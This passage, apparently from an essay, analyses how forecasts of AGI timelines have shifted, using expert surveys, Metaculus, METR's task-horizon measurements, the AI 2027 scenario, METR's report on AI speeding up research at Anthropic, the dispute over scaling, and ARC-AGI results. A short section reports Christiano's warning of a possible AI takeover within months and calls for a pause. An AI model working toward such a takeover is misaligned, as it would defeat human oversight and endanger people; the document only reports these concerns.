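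A change in who answered probably does not explain either change in the forecasts. The 2023 survey added four publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Both changes were also statistically significant among the respondents they could test.

The same respondents' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay. The 50% dates for these tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks also covered in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Faster expected progress on the listed tasks therefore does not by itself explain why researchers' HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier.

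Part of the explanation is that most of the tasks were already close. Respondents expected all but six of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey within ten years, and a task that is eight years away can't move 13 years closer. But researchers may also have changed their minds about how the tasks are related. Machines will probably master the whole list much sooner if one method works for every task than if each task needs its own invention. A researcher who concluded from ChatGPT that one method works for essays, programming and mathematics could move their HLMI forecast much closer without changing the forecast for any single task. The survey had no question about methods, so this second explanation is a guess.

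Researchers' impressions of progress in their own areas do not explain the shift either. In 2023, 60% said their area had advanced faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. The share was 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was 14 years later than in 2023.

### How the wording changes the date

The questions about HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly equivalent, but the forecast dates differed in every survey, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024.

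Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a long delay, but respondents to both questions were instructed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Some may have considered adoption anyway, since "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of the economy.

Grace and colleagues mention two other differences. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people asked about "every task" in the abstract. They may also be more likely to answer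 that full automation is nearly impossible, which makes the average date later.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether researchers really expected machines to do everything better than people, including AI research, and then to leave some jobs to humans for two generations. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily believed both things. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so each group would probably have answered much like the other if given the other's question. The criticism therefore applies to the surveyed population as a whole, whose members don't have a single date in mind that either question would measure.

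Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who named a year for each of three probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away. Those who instead gave probabilities for three fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, put it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern. This may be because people with only a vague expectation can give a modest probability for every fixed year, but have to choose a specific year when asked when the chance will reach 50%.

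This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift from 2060 to 2047. The shift is still real, because AI Impacts used both forms in both surveys, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. Comparisons with other surveys are less reliable. In their 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom asked everyone for years, the form that produces earlier dates, which may explain some of the 21 years between their result and the 2016 result.

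### Who answers

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the best early evidence on how a researcher's field affects their forecast, because they asked four groups the same question. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors.

People who think general intelligence is centuries away have little reason to attend a conference on how to build it, so the AGI group was self-selected for optimism. It was also self-selected by research paradigm, since many people at the early AGI conferences were designing complete minds with separate parts for memory, reasoning and learning, while most highly cited researchers worked on narrower problems. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot show whether optimism or research paradigm produced the ten-year difference between their forecasts.

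Some large differences have no obvious connection with paradigm. Everitt and colleagues report that in 2016, researchers from Asia expected HLMI more than 30 years sooner than those from North America, with Europeans in between. Grace and colleagues, who classify people by where they took their first degree, found that the Asian group also expected HLMI significantly sooner in 2022 and 2023. These people published at the same conferences and mostly used the same methods, so a difference three times the size of the one between AGI enthusiasts and leading researchers can arise within one paradigm.

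The December 2024 survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies. It sampled people who had published in six academic venues in 2023, and Portfolio reports that the survey team expects company researchers to be missing because those companies publish less and less there. About 10% of those invited replied. If company staff do expect HLMI sooner, as interviews suggest, a fuller sample would have produced a date before 2042.

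*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the staff of Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, with American adults. By 2030, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff know more about current models, but they also chose to work for an AI company, have a stake in its success and often do the kind of work, such as programming, that language models do best. People with more expertise do not always expect earlier dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) expected one programming milestone two years before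 the AI experts did.

### Hinton, Bengio, Brooks and Legg

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation and AlexNet, told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. The same week he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

Hinton had believed in neural networks for half a century, but language models changed his view of how they compare with brains. He had assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. He told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model has at most about a trillion. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than the brain's. Copies of a digital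 network can also share what each has learned by exchanging weights, which people cannot do. But his comparison measures the amount of knowledge, and a model is trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it is weaker evidence about how efficiently either one learns.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it might be a few years or decades away. The two ranges overlap, and the main change is that he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within a few years, which he had previously dismissed.

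Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist who built robots without central plans, kept his predictions about robot intelligence unchanged after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. He had made them on 1 January 2018, in a list of dated predictions that he has reviewed every January since. He expected no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none with a six-year-old's understanding of people in his lifetime. In 2023 he said that language models are good at producing what an answer should sound like, which is different from what the answer should be. Brooks has always held that intelligence starts with perceiving and acting in the world. His milestones reflect that view, so better text counts for little towards them.

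Shane Legg of DeepMind kept his date for the opposite reason: language models were roughly what he had been expecting. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he again left his forecast unchanged, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025. In 2023 he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. He said he had formed this view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's argument that computing power would keep growing exponentially. He reasoned that data would grow too, and that learning methods able to use both would become very valuable.

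Keeping the same date can still involve a small revision. A probability curve with Legg's mean and most likely year puts about a fifth of the probability before the end of 2023. When those years passed without general AI, that alone should have lowered his estimate of the chance of arrival by 2028. Legg kept it at 50%, so he must have found the progress in those years slightly encouraging.

The same result can move a sceptic a long way and a believer hardly at all, even if both interpret it in the same way. Let p be the probability that current methods suffice. Bayes' rule updates it like this:

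new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if current methods suffice ÷ chance of it if they do not)

Suppose a result is four times as likely if current methods suffice. Somebody with p = 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 1, so p rises to 0.5. Somebody with p = 0.8 goes from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, so p rises to 0.94. With the same median waits as in the earlier example, 5 years if current methods suffice and 30 if they do not, the forecasts change as follows:

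| Invented example | 50% date before | 50% date after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, p = 0.2 | 21 years away | 11 years away |
| Believer, p = 0.8 | 6 years away | 5 years away |

Anyone who reads large revisions as a sign that the evidence was strong should therefore also ask where the forecaster started.

### Metaculus

Surveys take place every few years, but users of the forecasting site Metaculus can revise their predictions at any time. Two of its questions have become standard references. The "weakly general" question requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The "first general AI system" question requires a system to pass a harder Turing test, score highly on exams in many subjects, write programs and use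 a robot to assemble a model car.

Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on these criteria shrank from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. The decline has not been steady:

| Metaculus median | March 2023, just after GPT-4 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | About 2025 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | About 2033 | October 2032 |

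The easier milestone, weak general AI, was forecast to be about two years away in both 2023 and 2026. The date for the harder one hardly changed, so the gap between them halved, from eight years to four. Language models passed tests like the exam long ago, and the easier date now more likely depends on the remaining conditions, such as the requirement that one system meet all of them, including the video game. That would explain the delay better than three years of progress having made weak general AI harder to reach. Users may be forecasting when somebody will run the right demonstration as much as when machines will have the ability.

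### Results, beliefs about methods, and other people

A forecaster may revise a date because of a new result, a changed belief about which methods can succeed, or the opinions of others. Hinton revised his for the first two reasons, since GPT-4's knowledge changed his mind about backpropagation. For most survey respondents, these causes can't be separated because they arrived in the same year. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT, two widely signed letters about the dangers of AI, and the first government efforts to regulate it all came in the months before their 2023 survey. A researcher who changed a forecast in October 2023 may have tried ChatGPT, read the letters, or noticed that Hinton had changed his mind.

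Surveys can influence later answers. The paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed of 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so some people who answered in 2022 and 2023 had probably seen the earlier dates. Metaculus users can see the site's current median before they enter their own forecasts. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute all show a move towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the signal stronger because the methods are independent. But the people who use these methods follow the same news and read one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they made their forecasts independently.

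A survey could isolate beliefs about methods by asking about them directly. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews did this with 103 researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. 52% of respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be.

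Yet 66% thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. The two majorities must overlap, so at least 18% of respondents gave one of these answers and also said that a breakthrough was necessary. Some of them may have answered carelessly, and the sample is small. But people can consistently hold both views if they expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps because so many researchers, with so much money and computing power, are looking for it.

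## Forecasts from task length and automated research, 2025 and 2026

Cotra's 2020 model projected how much compute companies could afford, but nobody could measure how close that compute had brought them to general AI. In 2025 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems, published a measure of ability based on the length of task a model can complete, which forecasters could extrapolate. Forecasts that extend this trend take the current approach to AI as given, and mostly leave out what happens if it is not enough to reach general AI.

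### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon master most benchmarks, and the harder tests that replace them use different scales, so their scores do not form one long trend. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing people:

1. METR collected about 170 tasks in fields such as programming, cybersecurity and machine learning. The shortest take a software developer about a second, and the longest take an expert about eight hours.
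2. Skilled people did the tasks, and METR recorded their times.
3. Each model attempted the same tasks, and METR scored the attempts.
4. METR fitted a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. The model may need only a few minutes.

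The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k determines how steeply success falls. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which makes k about 0.58. On this curve, the model would complete 71% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 11% of tasks that take a person 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. The upper end of METR's error range for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

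METR's first study covered 13 models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, completed no task that took people more than a minute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three months in 2024. METR calculated that the horizon would reach 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031 if the trend continued.

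### From twelve hours to a month of work

By February 2026 METR had measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A month of work is 167 ÷ 12, or about 14, times as long. Since log2(14) is about 3.8, the horizon has to double 3.8 times. The date then depends on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait from February 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), trend since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
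| 4 months | Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of April 2026 | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 207 days | Roughly the seven-month trend since 2019 | 26 months | April 2028 |

All three dates are earlier than the range METR gave in 2025, because even the slow trend now starts from a much longer horizon. If the true starting horizon in February was 20% lower, the date would be only one to two months later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay it more. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon, and a gap of that size adds 14 months at four months per doubling.

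The fast trend may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' spending on compute. While that share is small, a company can multiply it without much affecting its total budget. Going from 2% to 20% of the budget is a tenfold increase, but a second tenfold increase would require twice the budget.

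METR's tasks also cannot show whether the trend is continuing. In May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that its measurements above that length were unreliable, and the 167-hour target is about ten times longer.

Even an accurate extrapolation would only predict when models will reach a certain benchmark result. A model with a horizon of 167 hours would still fail half of the month-long tasks, and those tasks would come from a few technical fields. METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, which involves unclear instructions, strategic decisions and other people. When readers took the 2025 study to mean that AGI would arrive within five years, Second Thoughts replied that the study revealed little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. To forecast AGI from task length, a forecaster has to assume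 how long a horizon AGI requires and how well software skills carry over to other work.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, avoids part of this problem by forecasting an intermediate step. The group thinks AI must first become very good at AI research, and that the systems it then helps to build will master the rest. I. J. Good once predicted that such an intelligence explosion would happen in 1978. In the project's version, it starts with software development.

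In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, describes AI agents improving gradually during 2025 and 2026. In the scenario, coding agents then speed up AI research so much that AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The summary's subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", indicates that the timing is uncertain.

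*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had. A significant reason was a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published that April. They forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The three also cited rapid growth in sales of coding agents and their own grading of *AI 2027*, which suggested that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

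Kokotajlo also shortened the task horizon he thought an automated coder needed. He had required 80% success on tasks that take a person three years, but reduced the task length to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so a fair part of the revision may have come from his judgement of one model rather than from the measured trend.

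| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last two rows is harder to reach. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define this milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.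 The most important reason for the change in their forecasts was a report that METR had published five days earlier.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how fast the company's models are improving and how much of that speed comes from AI. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the central findings:

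- Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Taking all the evidence together, METR put progress on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
- METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.
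- METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

METR guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI's part of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6. Lifland and colleagues use the 1.7 figure and calculate that it is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They had earlier moved their dates later partly because they expected a smaller speed-up at this stage, so the figure bears directly on that revision.

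The estimate warrants caution. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself pointed out that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this evidence is weak. METR gave these quick answers little weight, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

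Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had worked on the 2020 scaling laws. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

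The cause is less certain than the acceleration. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and money can also pay for staff, data and experiments, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other.

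### Christiano, Cotra and other reactions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and member of OpenAI's board, made the most alarming statement that month. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that in a podcast interview Christiano also described a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano was describing a risk serious enough to act on, not giving a median date for general AI.

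Cotra, who by then worked at METR, said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In 2022 her median for transformative AI had been about 2040. She was describing what would follow if a trend continued, not giving a new median. She also said that the debate needed far more and better evidence.

These reactions do not independently confirm one another. AI Futures named METR's report as its biggest single source, Cotra works at METR, and she and Christiano are married. According to Mother Jones, most people in the AI safety community still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

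Readers who accepted METR's figures also disagreed about the date. Mowshowitz had already expected something similar from the companies' own statements, so he changed his views only slightly. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance.

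### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's main objection is that forecasters overestimate the length of tasks that models can complete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published data on how often their models complete tasks from the companies' own work. From these data, Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. The 80% horizons that forecasters infer from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length by a factor of more than 100.

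Part of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long over a task as specialists who work in that area every day. Dividing by ten still leaves a gap of about three times for OpenAI and four for Google. Naam attributes much of the difference to how benchmark tasks are selected. A program must be able to mark them as right or wrong, and real research has fewer tasks of that kind.

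A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 20 months, because it equals about five doublings at four months each. The more serious part of Naam's argument is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. If that continues, extending the benchmark trend will give dates that are increasingly too early.

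But this evidence covers only a few months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method between its two releases of data. Researchers may also give a better model vaguer or harder jobs, which would lower its success rate on tasks of a given length even as its ability improved. Still, the data are closer to real AI research than METR's tasks are, because they come from people trying to build better AI.

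Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. METR's interviews at Anthropic suggested that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. A researcher who hands over many 15-minute jobs and checks the results could work much faster, even if the model cannot manage a day's research by itself. This is enough to explain a doubled pace of progress. It is weaker support for the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, because no person would then be dividing up the work, noticing mistakes or deciding which experiments are worth running.

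### How much of the gap is definition

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave much later dates. Its median expert put AGI at 2050 and its median superforecaster at 2047, if AGI arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding and requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Taken at face value, the expert median then implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

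Different definitions probably explain only a year or two of the gap between 2027 and 2050, which leaves about twenty years unexplained. The 2027 forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, which has to master only one occupation, whereas the panel's AGI has to master all of them. But AI Futures also forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is close to the panel's target, and gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

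Some of the remaining difference comes from when the forecasts were made and what they assumed. The panel answered before METR's report. After it came out, Lifland shortened his timeline to a superhuman AI researcher by about three years. The AI Futures forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, while the panel's members could allow for regulation or a pause.

Most of the remaining difference depends on beliefs about feedback, meaning how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that two targets are 3 and 24 years away at the old pace of progress, and that the pace has just doubled and will keep doubling every year. The wait for a target W years away at the old pace is then log2(1 + W × ln 2 ÷ 2) years, which is about 1 year for the first target and 3.2 years for the second.

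| Work left at the old pace | Wait if the pace stays doubled | Wait if the pace doubles again every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 24 years | 12 years | 3.2 years |

Choosing the harder definition adds 21 years at the old pace, but only about two with strong feedback. A forecaster who expects strong feedback will therefore give similar dates for automated AI research and for AGI, while one who expects little feedback may put them decades apart. The effects of definitions and feedback on a forecast can't be separated completely.

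The example assumes that faster research can shorten all the remaining work. Some of it may depend on slow experiments or on an idea that existing systems are no better at finding than people are. The panel's median is not enough to tell whether its members expect weak feedback or doubt that the current approach can reach AGI at all. Sarma and colleagues write that people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind later dates if AI either completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

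## The dispute over whether language models are enough

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that developers can build one by training language models further and giving them better tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects models that are good at programming and research to produce the next generation of models. He wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", according to Sarma and colleagues. In January 2026 he predicted that models would perform like Nobel laureates in several fields within one or two years. Other prominent researchers think language models lack some human ability that scaling will not give them, though they disagree about which one.

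### What the critics think is missing

In an AFP report that Fortune (2025) published, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI. He thinks a machine needs a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what its own actions would change, so that it can plan. He has also argued that language models' errors accumulate. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each token and can't recover, its chance of getting through an answer of n tokens is:

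chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an error-free output is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. The formula is right, but many models can now recover from errors by checking and correcting their work. That weakens the argument about errors but doesn't address the one about world models.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A network is given part of a video and predicts a compact description of the rest instead of every pixel. If the video shows a car approaching a junction, the network should learn to predict whether the car will turn and ignore how the leaves move on the trees. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models.

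Supporters of scaling often cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, but Sutton himself doubts that language models are the right method to scale. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that they have no goal in the world that would make one outcome better than another. He wants an agent that acts, observes the result and keeps learning from rewards throughout its life, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

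Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training examples. He wants hybrids that combine them with explicit symbols and rules, a position close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's. François Chollet, a software engineer who designed the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, not the skills someone already has. He proposes using neural networks to guide a search for short programs that explain a few examples.

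Andrej Karpathy and Ilya Sutskever, who helped to found OpenAI, are less hostile to language models. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that AI agents still can't remember what someone teaches them on the job. He described this as one of several problems that researchers have to solve, and he expects them to do so within the present approach. Sutskever told Patel the following month that models generalise far worse than people. In his view, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 had given way to a new age of research. He has an idea about how to fix generalisation but has not disclosed it.

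These proposals conflict. Marcus wants researchers to build in the kind of structure that Sutton thinks machines should discover for themselves. LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, while the chapter on embodied AI in a report by the scientific society AAAI (2025) argues that watching video does not teach an agent how to act. If language models failed, that would therefore be little evidence for any particular replacement.

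### What the AAAI survey asked

The same report included the survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, is narrower than the survey's wording, which covers every current approach.

The statement is about methods and contains no date. Researchers could call success by scaling alone "very unlikely" whether they expected one modest new idea to complete AGI in 2028 or didn't expect AGI until 2200. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. AAAI's panel worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first models trained to reason were only months old, and respondents may have disagreed about whether to include them.

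Most of the 475 respondents were academics. Only 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI let respondents choose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% chose reasoning and 31% embodied AI, so the 76% is probably a share of only some of the 475.

Among those who chose reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. There is no agreed way to count techniques, so the figure is better evidence of sympathy for hybrids like those Marcus proposes than of how much symbolic AI would be necessary.

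### When an addition becomes a new paradigm

Supporters of language models can accept that scaling alone is not enough, because developers have already added new methods without abandoning the models. The most important addition is reasoning training:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text.
2. They give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding.
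3. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including its working.
4. A training algorithm changes the weights to make the working in successful attempts more likely.

Developers also let models use tools. The model writes a request for a calculation or a web search, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text. An agent repeats this process until it finishes a task.

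Reasoning training only partly changed the paradigm. Models used the same kind of network and still got most of their knowledge from predicting text. But training rewarded correct answers as well as likely words, and developers began to measure how accuracy improved when a model wrote out more reasoning steps before answering. The method came from reinforcement learning, Sutton's field, but his objection still stands because the model stops learning when developers release it.

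For a forecast, it matters less whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm than how long the idea took to find and how much existing work carried over. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method four months later. Both companies started from language models they already had and used the same kinds of chips as before. Developers who switched to LeCun's architecture could probably keep the chips and much of the engineering, but they would have to train new models from scratch.

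The cost in time determines how much the dispute affects a date. In the earlier mixture formula, p is the probability that the current approach suffices, and in the earlier example the median wait was 5 years if it did and 30 if it did not. Suppose that finding and adding the missing idea takes only two more years, so that the second median is 7:

| Chance of arrival within 10 years | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 |
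|---|---|---|
| Median wait of 30 years without a sufficient approach | about 64% | about 32% |
| Median wait of 7 years without a sufficient approach | about 73% | about 65% |

With the shorter wait, a believer and a sceptic differ by 8 percentage points instead of 32. So even if a new idea is needed, that may have little effect on the forecast.

Researchers tend to find the easier additions first, which weakens this reply. They have known since the late 1980s that a neural network often loses old skills when it learns new ones, and they still have no general solution, so continual learning may take much longer than reasoning training did. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger objection, that current systems may be unable to invent the architecture that would replace them. If so, automating AI research would speed up experiments and programming, but people would still have to find the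 missing idea at their usual pace.

### ARC-AGI, a critic's own test

Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to colour the largest shape red. The puzzles rely on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so knowing many facts helps little.

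Progress on these puzzles from scaling alone was slow. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 76%, or 88% with far more computation. Chollet was right that larger models trained only on text would not be enough, but the solution built on language models.

His foundation, ARC Prize, then released two harder versions:

| Version | Released | Leading models at first | Later result |
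|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | A few per cent | Over 90% by summer 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and remarks that extending the trend would put saturation at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached saturation in early September on one of its two scores.

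The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort:

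| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

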